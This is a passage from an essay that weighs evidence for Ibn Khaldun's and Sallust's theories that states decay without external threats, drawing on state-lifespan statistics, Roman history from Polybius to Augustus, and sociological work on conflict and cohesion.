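This claim is stronger than such a test can support. Nobody knows how willing the inhabitants of a tenth-century border district were to die for each other, so the test has to use the district's location as a proxy for their solidarity. If frontier districts did produce more large states, solidarity is only one possible explanation. People on a violent border also get more practice at fighting, rulers station troops there, and there may be weakly held land on the other side. To show that solidarity was the cause, one would have to measure it before the expansion,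 using evidence other than military success. Inferring solidarity from success would make the theory circular, as Ibn Khaldun's becomes when readers take "asabiyya" to mean power.

The European test is also mainly about how states rise. It says little about whether their founders' descendants stop supporting each other.

Turchin and colleagues published a more ambitious simulation in 2013. Madge, Colavizza and colleagues rebuilt it from scratch in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019). The simulation divides Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide and runs from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Each square starts as its own state and can acquire "ultrasocial" traits, meaning institutions that get unrelated people to cooperate. These traits help a state win wars and hold together, but they tend to disappear with time. War spreads them because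 a winner may impose its traits on the land it conquers, and it is more likely to do so as military technology spreads from the steppes.

The researchers compared how often each square belonged to a large state in the simulation and in history. For the three successive thousand-year periods, the 2013 simulation accounted for 56, 65 and 48 per cent of the variation. The rebuilt version accounted for 66, 66 and 49 per cent, a respectable result for a model that does not include kings or religions.

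The simulation is much less useful as a test of decay. The programmers built in the loss of cooperative traits, so its results can't show that peace erodes them. Madge and colleagues also found that individual simulated states did not resemble real ones in size, shape or lifetime. Every state had at least a 5 per cent chance of disintegrating in each two-year step, and at that rate half would be gone within 27 years. When Madge and colleagues made states prefer weaker targets, as one might expect of real conquerors, the match with history became considerably worse (22, 39 and 26 per cent).

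### Are old states more likely to end?

Survival analysis, which actuaries use to study human deaths, measures how a state's risk of ending changes with age, whatever the cause. In the simplest case the risk is the same every year, so a state that has lasted 300 years is as likely to end in the next year as one that has lasted 20. The share of states that reach age *t* is then e^(−*t*/τ), where τ is the average lifespan.

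Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) found that empires fit this pattern. It used the dates of about 40 ancient empires, from 3000 BC to AD 600, and the best-fitting average lifespan was about 220 years. At that average, an empire's risk of ending is a little under half a per cent a year, and 58 per cent of empires would outlast Ibn Khaldun's 120 years. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* describes the same pattern in the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911. However long a group of reigns had already lasted, half of them ended within the next ten years. Any enemies and grievances that accumulated around an emperor apparently made no difference to this risk, though a reign is not a dynasty.

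Scheffer and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer from Arbesman in a larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states*. They analysed 324 premodern states from a database called MOROS and found that a state's risk of ending rises over its first 200 years and then levels off, so that a few states survive for millennia. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that they found a similar pattern among 291 societies in Seshat, another historical database. The two sets aren't independent, because Kemp and a colleague used Seshat as one of their sources when they built MOROS (Kemp 2024, *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*).

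The newest large count, Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025), returns to the idea that an empire's risk of ending stays the same as it ages. It covers 168 empires, which lasted an average of 298 years, with a median of 210. Ciliberti found no significant difference between their lifespans and the constant-risk curve (p = 0.71), but he points out that this doesn't prove the curve is right. The test is also lenient, because he took the curve's average from the same empires he compared with it.

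Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as one state. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as a single case but counts each Chinese dynasty separately. In MOROS an ending may be a complete collapse, a coup, or a change of constitution such as Rome's from republic to empire. These choices can create or remove a pattern. In *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), the Santa Fe Institute's account of work by Scheffer and colleagues, one of the researchers says Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. But the Han lasted more than 400 years if one ignores a usurper in the middle, and the Song lasted 319 if one ignores their loss of the north.

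A constant average risk can also hide ageing. Suppose that some states are fragile from the start, others are sturdy, and all weaken with time. The fragile ones end early, so the survivors are mostly sturdy, which can cancel the effect of ageing on the average risk. The early loss of fragile states cannot make the average risk rise, so the early rise in Scheffer and colleagues' curve is better evidence for ageing than the later plateau is against it.

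States missing from the data could produce such a rise, though. A kingdom that fell apart after five years may have left no record, or may never have grown large enough for anyone to list it. If short-lived states are missing, young states look safer than they were, and nobody can say how many are missing.

None of the studies finds that a state's risk of collapse keeps rising after its second century, as the risk of death does for people in old age. They also don't support Ibn Khaldun's idea that empires with more provinces last longer. *Cliopatria* (2025), a database of states since 3400 BC, includes nearly 700 that were large and lasted at least 50 years. States became far bigger after 500 BC but did not last longer.

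An empire's size also gives little warning of its fall. Ciliberti roughly measured size by the number of modern countries an empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew by about half and then stayed at their largest until they fell. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably before falling, over roughly the last fifth of their existence.

### Ibn Khaldun's 120 years and the Ottoman exception

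The lifespans of the dynasties Ibn Khaldun knew best are fairly close to his figure. The dates below are conventional, and those for the Almohads and Marinids start when they captured their capitals.

| Dynasty | Dates | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Almoravids (Morocco and Spain) | about 1050–1147 | about 97 |
| Almohads (Morocco and Spain) | 1147–1269 | 122 |
| Marinids (Morocco) | 1248–1465 | 217 |
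| Abbasids (Baghdad) | 750–1258 | 508 |
| Ottomans (Turkey, the Balkans and the Arab lands) | about 1299–1922 | about 623 |

The Almohads miss the 120-year figure by only two years, but by 28 if one counts from their founder's mission in about 1121. One can make the Abbasids fit as well. Their Turkish guards murdered a caliph in 861, 111 years after the dynasty took power. Iranian warlords took control of Baghdad in 945, and the last caliph there died in 1258. With so many dates to choose from, someone who believes in a 120-year lifespan can often find one that fits. On Ciliberti's constant-risk curve, only about 9 per cent of empires would end between their 100th and 140th years.

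The Ottoman dynasty lasted far longer than 120 years by any reasonable choice of dates. For much of the twentieth century, historians explained its long survival as a long decline that took up more than half the dynasty's life. In this account, the empire reached its peak under Suleiman, who ruled from 1520 to 1566, and then incompetent sultans, brought up in the seclusion of the palace, let the army and the administration decay. Bernard Lewis gave the best-known version in 1958.

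Specialists have since abandoned that story. Much of it came from Ottoman officials who wrote books of advice for sultans and had their own reasons to complain. One of them, Mustafa Ali, had failed to get the promotions he wanted. Writers had complained about their times even under Suleiman, in the supposed golden age. Some seventeenth-century officials had read Ibn Khaldun, so their accounts of decline may owe something to his theory and cannot count as independent evidence for it.

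Historians also re-examined the supposed signs of decline. The janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were already trading in the fifteenth century with no apparent harm to their discipline, although becoming shopkeepers and merchants was later said to have weakened them. The cavalry that lived off land grants did shrink, but the Ottomans were replacing it with musketeers. By the 1690s infantry made up 50 to 60 per cent of the army, as it did in the Habsburg army.

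The Ottomans roughly kept pace with their European rivals until the 1760s. They then fell behind, partly because they were at peace in the west from 1740 to 1768 and missed the military advances of the Seven Years' War. This shows that an army can lose strength without an enemy to fight, but not that Ottoman soldiers became less loyal to one another.

The Ottoman dynasty's survival also does not show that the janissaries were loyal. In 1622 they deposed and killed Sultan Osman II and put his uncle on the throne. Despite this conflict within the ruling group, the same family ruled for another three centuries.

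### What lifespans reveal about cohesion

If Scheffer and colleagues are right, states become easier to topple during their first two centuries. Declining cohesion is one possible cause, but the researchers mention others: environmental damage, growing complexity and inequality, and institutions that enrich the few at everyone else's expense.

In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) gets realistic state lifespans from population growth. His simulated farming states break down when their elites outgrow the positions available to them. The first states in an empty region take about 500 years to reach this point, but their successors start with larger populations and last only about 200. Internal breakdown ends about 30 per cent of the states, and growing neighbours annex the rest. The largest empires all break down from within, because few rivals are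 strong enough to conquer them before their elites grow too big. This result therefore does not show that empires need enemies to stay united.

*Inequality, unrest and the failure of states* (Lawson and Oak, 2018) models a state as several factions that pool their resources and divide them according to influence. Powerful factions receive more, which makes them more powerful still, until some weak faction would do better to rebel despite the losses involved. Each rebellion leaves less for the factions that remain loyal, so one can set off a cascade. In the model, the state is least stable when its leader is strongest. That leader resembles Ibn Khaldun's ruler who keeps the glory for himself, but the instability requires neither luxury nor a change of generation. Lawson and Oak offer historical illustrations but did not fit the model to data.

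Ibn Khaldun's account could produce the curve that Scheffer and colleagues found. If group feeling wears out over three generations and challengers appear at random, a dynasty's risk of falling will rise for about the first century and then stay level. A nearly constant risk wouldn't refute him either, because where strong challengers are rare, how long a dynasty lasts depends mostly on when one arrives.

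Studying how a society copes with trouble while it still exists would be more informative. *Resilience* describes the Pueblo farmers of the American south-west, who went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Violence rose each time, and each recovery was slower than the one before. This is direct evidence that the society was becoming less resilient, although crop failures or exhausted land might slow a recovery as much as quarrels do.

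One could record how often relatives within a ruling group killed each other, generals rebelled or troops changed sides, and check whether these events became more frequent before any outsider attacked. The survival studies don't record these events. Kemp has marked the Chinese dynasties that fell to coups or internal warlords, and hopes to add the causes and consequences of the other endings. Historians could then at least separate the dynasties that fell to outsiders from those that fell to insiders.

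## The Roman argument that fear of Carthage kept the peace at home

Roman writers recorded how their leaders quarrelled, rebelled and killed each other, information that the survival studies lack. They also had a theory about why this happened. Greek authors had worked out parts of it earlier, one of them before Rome first fought Carthage.

### Aristotle and Polybius on life after victory

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle remarks that most warlike states survive while they are fighting and come to ruin once they have won power over their neighbours. He compares them to a sword that loses its shine in peacetime. War forces people to be just and self-controlled, he says, whereas peace and pleasure tend to make them insolent, so people who live in comfort need these virtues more than soldiers do. He blames the lawgivers for training their citizens for war and never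 teaching them how to live in peace.

Aristotle's example elsewhere in the book is Sparta, which defeated Athens in 404 BC and lost its supremacy in Greece to Thebes thirty-three years later. Sparta lost to an outside army, and Aristotle is more interested in the character of its citizens than in whether they turned on one another. He also thinks a better education would have prevented the decline, so he does not hold that a state needs enemies.

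Polybius was a Greek politician whom the Romans brought to Italy as a hostage in 167 BC. He became a close friend of Scipio Aemilianus, the general who later destroyed Carthage. In *The Histories*, Polybius says danger from abroad makes the consuls (Rome's two chief magistrates), the Senate and the people act together and compete to be useful. When the danger has passed, they enjoy their success, listen to flatterers and become overbearing. So far he agrees with the later Roman argument, but he then says Rome's constitution supplies a cure.

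The cure is that each part of the state can obstruct the others. A consul on campaign needs the Senate to send grain, clothing and pay, and he needs the people to ratify his treaties. A single tribune, an official who answers to the people, can stop the Senate from deciding anything. Ordinary citizens depend on senators, who oversee public contracts and judge most important lawsuits. Most hold back from trying to dominate because they know they would meet resistance. On this account, fear still keeps the peace, but citizens fear each other's legal powers, which remain after a foreign enemy is defeated.

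Polybius also compares Athens to a ship, in a passage that Harland reproduces in *Cretans, Spartans, Carthaginians, and Romans*. During a storm the crew obey their captain, but once it is over they grow overconfident and quarrel. Some want to sail on and others to anchor, some let out the sails while others take them in, and they wreck the ship in harbour after surviving the open sea. Polybius left Athens out of his comparison of good constitutions because he thought the crowd's impulses decided everything there. The Athenians cooperated when they were in danger, whereas Rome's institutions kept its citizens cooperating all the time.

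Polybius was less confident about the long run. Walbank's *Polybius and the Roman State* (1964) quotes his prediction that a state which has survived great perils and reached undisputed supremacy will become extravagant, that its citizens will compete too fiercely for office, and that mob rule will follow. The constitution can delay this but not prevent it. In this passage, the lack of a rival matters mainly because it allows a long period of prosperity, which causes the decline.

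Some scholars believed that Polybius added the gloomy passages after he watched Carthage burn. They pointed out that his friend Scipio wept at the sight and quoted Homer on the fall of Troy. Walbank is not persuaded, because generals of the period often wept over people they had just ruined, and Scipio went on to destroy Numantia in Spain. Polybius had also noticed signs of decline long before 146 BC. In his first book he already asks why the Romans, now masters of the world, can no longer launch fleets as large as those of their first war with Carthage.

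### What Scipio Nasica is supposed to have said

The best-known statement of the Roman argument comes from a debate held shortly before the last war with Carthage. Cato the Elder, a senator in his eighties, wanted the city destroyed. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, he dropped an African fig on the Senate floor and remarked that the country it came from was only three days' sail away. He ended every speech, whatever the subject, by demanding that Carthage be destroyed, while Publius Scipio Nasica, another leading senator, ended his by demanding that it be spared.

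Plutarch says that the Roman people were already behaving badly and ignoring the Senate. Nasica therefore wanted the fear of Carthage to restrain them like a bridle. He thought Carthage suited this purpose because it was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong for the Romans to despise. Cato drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He thought a dangerous neighbour was too great a risk for a people drunk on its own power, so Rome should remove the threat and then deal with its faults at home. In Plutarch's version, neither man thought that Carthage was keeping the Romans in order at the time, but they disagreed about whether things would get worse without it.

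Other ancient writers developed Nasica's speech. Diodorus, a Greek historian of the first century BC, has him say that Carthage forced the Romans to live in harmony and to govern their subjects fairly. Without Carthage, he warns, there will be civil war at home and hatred among the allies. Augustine, writing after the Goths sacked Rome in AD 410, has Nasica regard the citizens as children who need fear as their guardian. Augustine used the story to answer pagans who blamed Christianity for Rome's misfortunes. He wanted to show that the Romans had been corrupt long before Christ, and that when they had behaved well, they had done so out of fear rather than justice.

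It is doubtful whether Nasica gave this reason. Plutarch introduces it with the word "probably", which suggests that he or his source was supplying a motive. In the surviving summary of Livy's history, Nasica objects instead that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war. Polybius, who knew many of the people involved, says that the senators disagreed about how the war would look to foreigners. In 1960 Wilhelm Hoffmann argued that the whole debate was a later invention.

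Walbank finds Hoffmann's view unconvincing and thinks Polybius's praise of the constitution reads very much like a reply to Nasica. If he is right, somebody was making the argument within Polybius's lifetime. But Polybius might have been answering Greek philosophers, since Aristotle had linked peace with insolence long before. The evidence shows that the idea was available in 150 BC but not that it influenced how anyone voted, and Rome still went to war.

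### Sallust's three versions

Sallust (about 86–35 BC) had lived through one civil war and was writing during the next. He told the story three times, in *Catiline's War* (about 42 BC), *The War with Jugurtha* (about 40 BC) and the *Histories* (between 39 and 35 BC). These are the usual dates, which Paleo-Paz (2023) follows in *'Where Civil Blood Makes Civil Hands Unclean'*.

In *Catiline's War*, Sallust blames Rome's decline on wealth and leisure, as Ibn Khaldun blames luxury. He dates the decline from the destruction of Carthage but does not mention fear. Leisure and riches, he says, made people lust for power and then for money. They became false, and chose their friends and enemies by what they could get from them. These vices grew slowly at first, and the Romans sometimes punished them, but in the end they spread like a plague.

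Sallust returns to the subject in *The War with Jugurtha* and adds fear to his explanation. Before 146 BC, he says, the Senate and people governed together in moderation because they feared the enemy. Once that fear was gone, the nobles abused their rank and the people abused their freedom, and between them they tore the state apart. But he also says that parties and factions arose from peace and an abundance of everything people value, and he doesn't choose between the two causes.

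He says the nobles won because they were better organised, while the common people were many and scattered. A few men controlled the treasury, the provinces, the public offices and the triumphs. Ordinary citizens were burdened with military service and poverty, and while soldiers were away, powerful neighbours drove their parents and small children off the land. This account of one group exploiting another would make sense even if nobody had ever feared Carthage.

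In the last version, the *Histories*, of which only fragments survive, Sallust traces discord back to Rome's beginnings and attributes it to human nature, which is restless and always struggling for freedom, glory or power. After the Romans expelled their kings, the nobles ruled fairly only as long as they feared an attack by Tarquin, the last king, and a war with the Etruscans. Then they began to treat the plebeians, the common people, like slaves, beating them and taking their land, until the plebeians took up arms, left the city for a nearby hill and won the right to elect tribunes. The second war with Carthage ended these struggles, but once the threat from Carthage had gone, the Romans were free to resume them.

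Scholars disagree about whether Sallust changed his mind about when Rome's discord began. Paleo-Paz thinks he kept moving its origin further back as he grew more pessimistic. *Catiline's War* puts the serious decline as late as Sulla's return from the East in 83 BC, *Jugurtha* puts it at the fall of Carthage in 146 BC, and in the *Histories* the causes are present from the start. The conference paper *Cycles of History* argues that Sallust always believed the Romans swung between faction and harmony, and were harmonious only when they had an enemy to fear. On this reading, he exaggerated the virtue of early Rome in *Catiline's War* to make Catiline, an indebted noble who plotted to seize power in 63 BC, look worse by comparison. Miller (2015), in *Idealization and Irony in Sallust's Jugurtha*, suggests that the picture of Rome before 146 BC is so plainly wrong that Sallust may have meant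 readers to disbelieve it.

These disagreements affect how reliable the first two versions are as history. They affect the *Histories* less, because Sallust states the argument openly there and admits the early strife that the other two leave out.

### Whether fear creates unity or hides division

Fear has a different role in the *Histories* than in *Jugurtha*. In *Jugurtha* it preserves good morals, and the Romans who feared Carthage seem to have been better people than their grandchildren. In the *Histories*, Romans of every generation want to dominate one another or to escape being dominated, and fear of an enemy leads them to postpone that struggle.

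Kapust (2011), in *Channeling Conflict through Antagonistic Rhetoric in the War with Catiline*, argues that collective fear supported cohesion in a society full of underlying rivalry, and that its loss also weakened people's attachment to the community. Kapust adds that the rivalry was harmless while ambitious Romans competed to beat foreigners, but later they competed to beat each other. This would explain the change only if the Romans had run out of foreigners to fight, but they went on fighting in Spain, Gaul, Africa and the East, and their generals went on holding triumphs.

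If fear creates real attachment, people who have faced death together should go on caring for one another after the danger has passed. Ibn Khaldun also thought shared danger had this effect. The bond would fade as the people who remembered the danger died. A Roman who first fought at 17 in the last year of Hannibal's war would have been 73 when Carthage fell and 86 when Tiberius Gracchus died. On this account, strife might have returned about when it did even if the Romans had left Carthage standing.

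If fear only hides division, people should soon return to the same quarrels once the fear is gone. There is some evidence for this. Gracchus was killed in 133 BC in a dispute over public land, and the Romans had fought over public land before Hannibal. In 232 BC the tribune Gaius Flaminius, against the Senate's wishes, persuaded the people to divide up land taken from the Gauls in northern Italy. Hannibal invaded fourteen years later, and for a long time the Romans had more urgent concerns. After the war they also had a great deal of confiscated land in southern Italy to dispute.

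The two accounts also call for different remedies. People who dislike each other but fear a common enemy will be no closer to agreement after fifty years of fear, and their grievances may have grown. They need to settle those grievances, which another enemy would only postpone. But if the fear was building something, a people at peace would need another way to build it, such as the education Aristotle wanted.

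Niccolò Machiavelli turned the Roman argument into a general rule in his *Discourses on Livy*, written in Florence in about 1517. In book II, chapter 25, he writes that idleness and peace usually divide republics, and that fear and war unite them. His example is the Etruscan city of Veii, which attacked Rome in the early fifth century BC after seeing its nobles and plebeians quarrel. The attack reunited the Romans, who won. Machiavelli concludes that it is a mistake to attack a divided city to profit from its divisions. He advises leaving it at peace, winning its trust and offering to mediate. If the factions come to blows, he recommends giving the weaker side a little help, enough to keep the fight going but not enough to alarm everybody.

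In book I, Machiavelli argues that the struggle between the Roman nobles and plebeians produced good laws and kept the city free. He also blames the dispute over land for the republic's destruction, so even he does not attribute Rome's civil wars to the loss of an enemy alone.

### Was Rome at peace with itself before 146 BC?

Sallust's argument about Carthage depends on four claims:

1. While the Romans feared Carthage, they lived at peace with each other.
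2. They did so because they were afraid.
3. They stopped being afraid when they destroyed Carthage.
4. The strife that followed happened because the fear had gone.

If all of these are true, a sufficiently frightening new enemy should have brought the Romans back together.

The early republic was far from peaceful at home. According to tradition, the plebeians walked out of the city in 494 BC, again in 449 and for the last time in about 287. During most of this period Rome had plenty of enemies within a few days' march. Livy says that in 494 the army mutinied and left when it was under orders to march against the Aequi, a hill people to the east. He was writing more than four centuries later and the details may be invented, but the pattern is believable, because the plebeians could bargain hardest when an enemy threatened and the nobles needed soldiers.

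Sallust's own account supports this. He says in the *Histories* that debt weighed heavily on the plebeians because they had to pay for Rome's continual wars and fight in them. If war caused the debt and the debt caused the revolt, then Rome's enemies were helping to divide it. Sallust could reply that a border war is not frightening enough to unite anyone. That may be so, but then we need a way to tell how frightened the Romans were without relying on whether they quarrelled.

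The last plebeian walkout came about seventy years before Hannibal invaded Italy, and it ended with a law that made the plebeian assembly's decisions binding on all citizens. By then plebeians could also hold the consulship. These concessions had probably ended most of the old conflict well before the second war with Carthage, though Sallust credits that war with ending it. They are also the kind of cause Polybius had in mind.

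Even fear of Hannibal did not unite everyone on the Roman side. After he destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Capua and much of southern Italy went over to him. He had encouraged this by releasing captured Italian allies of Rome without ransom. In 209 BC twelve of the thirty Latin colonies told Rome they would supply no more men or money. The citizens of Rome itself did hold together, which is the best evidence for Sallust's argument. But they had no alternative, while the allies could make a separate peace with Hannibal, as many of them did.

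Sallust considered the years between the second and third wars with Carthage, from 201 to 149 BC, the republic's best, but Rome had trouble at home in those years too. In 184 BC Cato campaigned against luxury and corruption as censor, the magistrate who supervised public morals. Walbank cites the inscription on Cato's statue, which credited him with rescuing a state that was about to fall. In 151 BC, with Carthage still standing, the tribunes imprisoned both consuls in a dispute over conscription for the war in Spain.

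Sallust was wrong to describe the earlier period as harmonious, but these quarrels were much less violent than the later ones. The consuls of 151 BC came out of prison alive. Ancient writers regarded the killing of Tiberius Gracchus in 133 as the first, or nearly the first, political bloodshed in the city since the time of the kings, and such bloodshed became common afterwards.

### When the fear ended, and what the Romans thought had gone wrong

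Ancient writers disagreed about when the decline began. *Morals, Politics, and the fall of the Roman Republic* (1982) notes that Livy organised his history around the fall of Carthage but also traced foreign luxury to 187 BC, when the army of Gnaeus Manlius Vulso came home from Asia Minor with plunder that included pedestal tables and sideboards. The article interprets Polybius as dating the decline from 146 BC. Walbank's reading seems more accurate, since the prediction about supremacy does not name Carthage, and Polybius elsewhere says that the Romans began to take bribes once they were fighting wars overseas.

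| Date (BC) | Event | Writer | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 | Flaminius distributes public land | Polybius | Politicians courted the people |
| 187 | Vulso's army returns from Asia Minor | Livy | Foreign luxury |
| 168 | Rome overthrows the kingdom of Macedon | Polybius | Wealth, and the belief that nobody could now challenge Rome |
| 154 | A pair of censors hold office | Piso, a historian of the Gracchan period | Loss of sexual restraint |
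| 146 | Rome destroys Carthage | Sallust | Wealth and loss of fear |
| 83 | Sulla's army returns from the East | Sallust | Soldiers who had learned to loot and live well |

Most of these dates mark the arrival of money or new habits, and only 168 and 146 BC involve the loss of an enemy. Polybius says that the young men of Rome ran wild after 168 partly because they believed Rome's supremacy was now beyond dispute. If he was right about their mood, the fear had gone twenty-two years before Carthage was destroyed. Cato's fig also suggests this, because senators who were already afraid of Carthage would not have needed the demonstration. But Cato's campaign succeeded, so either the senators were more anxious than they looked or they had other reasons for wanting the war.

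The disagreement over dates may be a product of Roman politics. *The rise of the Roman Empire was not due to wild dissipative partying* (DeLong, 2018) quotes the conclusion of an influential 1972 article by the historian Andrew Lintott, who argued that the whole tradition grew out of propaganda from the time of Gracchus. After Gracchus was killed in 133 BC, some people said that events had proved Nasica right, because the end of Carthage had released demagogues and would-be tyrants. This embarrassed Scipio Aemilianus, who had destroyed Carthage, so he blamed Greek luxury instead, pointing to Vulso's triumph and to Gracchus's connection with the rich kingdom of Pergamum in Asia Minor. Piso repeated Scipio's version, the philosopher Posidonius took up Nasica's, and Sallust combined the two.

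This would explain why Sallust names two causes and never separates them. Nasica's family also had something to gain, since his son led the senators who killed Gracchus. If the fall of Carthage had made men like Gracchus inevitable, the killers had only been dealing with the consequences.

However, a story that serves someone's interests can still be true. Lintott's argument is also more convincing about the link between decline and civil strife than about complaints of decline in general, which were common long before 133 BC, as Cato's statue shows. He does establish that the Roman writers are not independent witnesses. Several who blame the loss of Carthage may be repeating one speech that somebody attributed to Nasica after the event.

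### New enemies that did not restore the peace

Rome soon faced new enemies that frightened it. The Cimbri and Teutones, migrating peoples from northern Europe, defeated one Roman army after another from 113 BC. In 105 they destroyed two at once at Arausio, now Orange in southern France. Ancient writers put the Roman dead at 80,000, which is probably too high, but the defeat was Rome's worst since Cannae. The Romans lost partly because their two commanders would not cooperate. One, a noble, refused to take orders from the other, a consul from an undistinguished family, or even to share a camp with him while the enemy was in front of them.

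The Roman response to the disaster fits Sallust's argument better. The Romans elected the general Gaius Marius consul five years in a row, which had never happened before, and the nobles who despised him as an upstart put up with it. He beat the Teutones in 102 BC and the Cimbri in 101. The next year his ally, the tribune Saturninus, had a rival politician beaten to death, and a crowd then killed Saturninus by throwing roof tiles down on him. So the worst violence came just after the danger had passed, as one would expect if fear had been holding it back. But fear had not prevented all violence, because in about 103, with both peoples still undefeated, a crowd drove off with stones the tribunes who were trying to block the trial of the noble who had commanded at Arausio.

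Miller observes that Sallust describes several occasions in *Jugurtha* when Romans feared an enemy, including the Gallic and German threat at the end of the book, and that the fear never does them any good. This is a problem for Sallust's theory, unless Miller is right that Sallust didn't fully mean it.

The case of Mithridates is worse for the theory. In 88 BC Mithridates, king of Pontus on the Black Sea, overran Rome's province of Asia and ordered the killing of tens of thousands of Romans and Italians there. The Senate had given the command against him to Sulla, then consul, but a tribune, Sulpicius, persuaded the people to transfer it to Marius. Sulla went to his soldiers, who expected to grow rich in the East and feared that Marius would take other men instead. They stoned the officers who came to take over the army, then followed Sulla to Rome. All but one of his own senior officers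 refused to go.

The threat from Mithridates failed to unite the Romans because he was hundreds of miles away and whoever commanded the war against him would win plunder and glory. While Sulla was fighting in Greece, his opponents seized Rome and murdered his supporters. Sulla made a lenient peace with Mithridates in 85 BC so that he could go home and fight them. By then Roman leaders feared each other far more than they feared the king.

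Sallust knew that this had happened. In the *Histories* he has the senator Philippus give a speech shortly after Sulla's death in 78 BC, when the former consul Lepidus was raising an army against the government. Philippus warns that Etruria is in revolt, the Spanish provinces are restless and Mithridates is waiting for his chance. He complains that each senator prays that the danger will miss him but makes no effort to stop it. Ancient historians composed such speeches themselves, so this is evidence of what Sallust thought rather than of what Philippus said. The speech describes people who are all afraid but still do not act together, because each hopes that the burden will fall on someone else.

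### Other reasons why the Romans fought each other

The missing enemy has several rivals as an explanation, and all of them come from Rome's conquests.

- **Land.** Rich Romans occupied large areas of public land and worked them with slaves taken in war. Gracchus wanted to limit their holdings and give the surplus to poor citizens. Modern historians disagree about how many small farmers had really lost their farms, but enough people wanted land to make the issue explosive.
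- **Army service.** Soldiers spent years abroad. In 107 BC Marius began to enlist volunteers who owned no property, and later generals did the same. The Senate gave such men no land or pension when they left the army, so they looked to their general for both.
- **Wealth from the provinces.** A governor could make a fortune, and the money paid for bribery and display at home. From 197 BC Rome usually elected six praetors a year, the magistrates below the consuls, but only two consuls. At least two-thirds of the praetors could therefore never reach the top. The same shortage of positions breaks up the states in Bennett's simulation.
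- **The Italian allies.** They supplied at least half of Rome's soldiers and had no vote there. In 91 BC many of them rebelled, and Rome ended most of the fighting by granting them citizenship. Sulpicius was trying to settle how the new citizens would vote when he took the command away from Sulla.

These causes explain particular events that the loss of Carthage does not. For example, a change in who the soldiers were and who would provide for them explains why a Roman army followed its general against Rome in 88 BC, when none had done so before.

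Lintott's own explanation is close to this. Empire brought riches, new customs and fiercer politics, but these are separate results, and none is enough to explain the others. He saw nothing new or wrong, by ancient standards, in using the profits of conquest to help the poor. But politicians had become more determined to get their way, because social pressures and competition for office had increased. He thought that lumping all this together as moral decline only confuses matters.

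### What can be said for Sallust

The weakest part of Sallust's theory is the claim that Romans were good while they feared Carthage and bad afterwards, and he had dropped most of it by the time he wrote the *Histories*. The later version is compatible with explanations based on land and army service, several of which Sallust mentions himself. Land and army service explain what the Romans quarrelled about, and fear could still explain why people with similar grievances in 200 BC did not kill each other over them. A noble who expected to need the plebeians as soldiers against Hannibal had a reason to compromise that his grandson did not have.

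This is reasonable, but the grandson needed soldiers too, for Spain and later for the war against the Cimbri. The defence works only if the Romans regarded these wars as less serious than the one against Hannibal. They probably did regard Spain that way, since no Spanish army was going to reach Rome, but it is harder to believe they saw the Cimbri that way after Arausio.

Sallust's defenders have a better explanation for why later enemies did not reunite Rome. Once Romans had started to kill each other, each side had reason to fear that it would not survive the other's victory, and no foreign king was as frightening as that. In Perseids' *Bellum Iugurthinum*, Sallust dates the start of open strife to the Gracchi, when nobles appeared who preferred true glory to unjust power. If a common enemy can prevent the first killing but cannot reconcile people after several hundred, the absence of Carthage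 might have mattered a great deal in 133 BC even though Mithridates made no difference in 88. We cannot tell from the Roman record whether this is true, because there is only one case and nobody can say what Gracchus's opponents would have done if Carthage had still been there.

The end of the civil wars counts against the idea that Rome needed an enemy to keep the peace at home. After Octavian, later called Augustus, defeated his last Roman rival in 30 BC, Rome had no major civil war for almost a century, even though no new enemy like Carthage had appeared. Augustus removed the means of civil war by keeping command of most of the legions himself. In AD 6 he also removed one of its main causes, soldiers' dependence on ambitious generals for land, by setting up a treasury to pay them when they retired. The peace doesn't show whether senators, who now kept quiet, liked each other or Augustus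 any better.

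## Does an enemy unite a group, and does its removal divide it?

The Roman argument is that an outside threat makes a group more cohesive, and that removing the threat leaves the group less cohesive than if the threat had stayed. Rome is only one case, but researchers have since deliberately set groups against each other and measured how people behave before, during and after wars. Most of their work tests only whether threats unite people.

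Suppose we could measure a group's cohesion, and that it scored 50 before a threat and 70 during it. After the threat ended, the score might stay at 70 if the danger had created a lasting attachment, return to 50 if the group lost only what the threat had added, or fall to 30 if old grievances had grown in the meantime. For Sallust's story to hold, cohesion must have fallen to something like 30, since Romans had quarrelled before they feared Carthage but had rarely killed each other over their quarrels. Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes if their study ends while the threat is still present.

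### The claim in modern sociology

The German sociologist Georg Simmel made both claims. In *The Sociology of Conflict*, a 1904 translation of work he later included in *Soziologie* (1908), he argues that fighting forces a group to centralise. The army is always the most centralised organisation in a society, he says, except perhaps for the fire brigade. The member states of a federation can stay independent in everything else, but they have to fight as one. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, Nicholas Spykman's 1925 summary of his work, he also thought that the end of a struggle often splits the side that won.

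The fire brigade has no enemy, which counts against the view that groups need one. It is centralised because fires spread quickly. Centralisation also produces obedience, which is different from cohesion.

In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser turned Simmel's remarks into a list of propositions and added conditions. A threat unites a group only if its members already think the group worth preserving and believe the danger is to all of them. Otherwise the threat may speed up the group's collapse.

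Twenty years later the political scientist Arthur Stein reviewed the evidence from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976). He concluded that the claim that an enemy unites a group was easy to illustrate but "not uniformly true". A threat unites a group only if the group already has some unity, the danger affects everyone, and cooperation offers a way of dealing with it. These conditions explain some of the Roman exceptions, such as the Italian allies who could save themselves by making a separate peace with Hannibal. They also make the claim harder to refute, because when a threat fails to unite a group, one can usually find a condition that the case did not meet. A fair test has to check the conditions before anyone knows the result.

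### Sherif's summer camp

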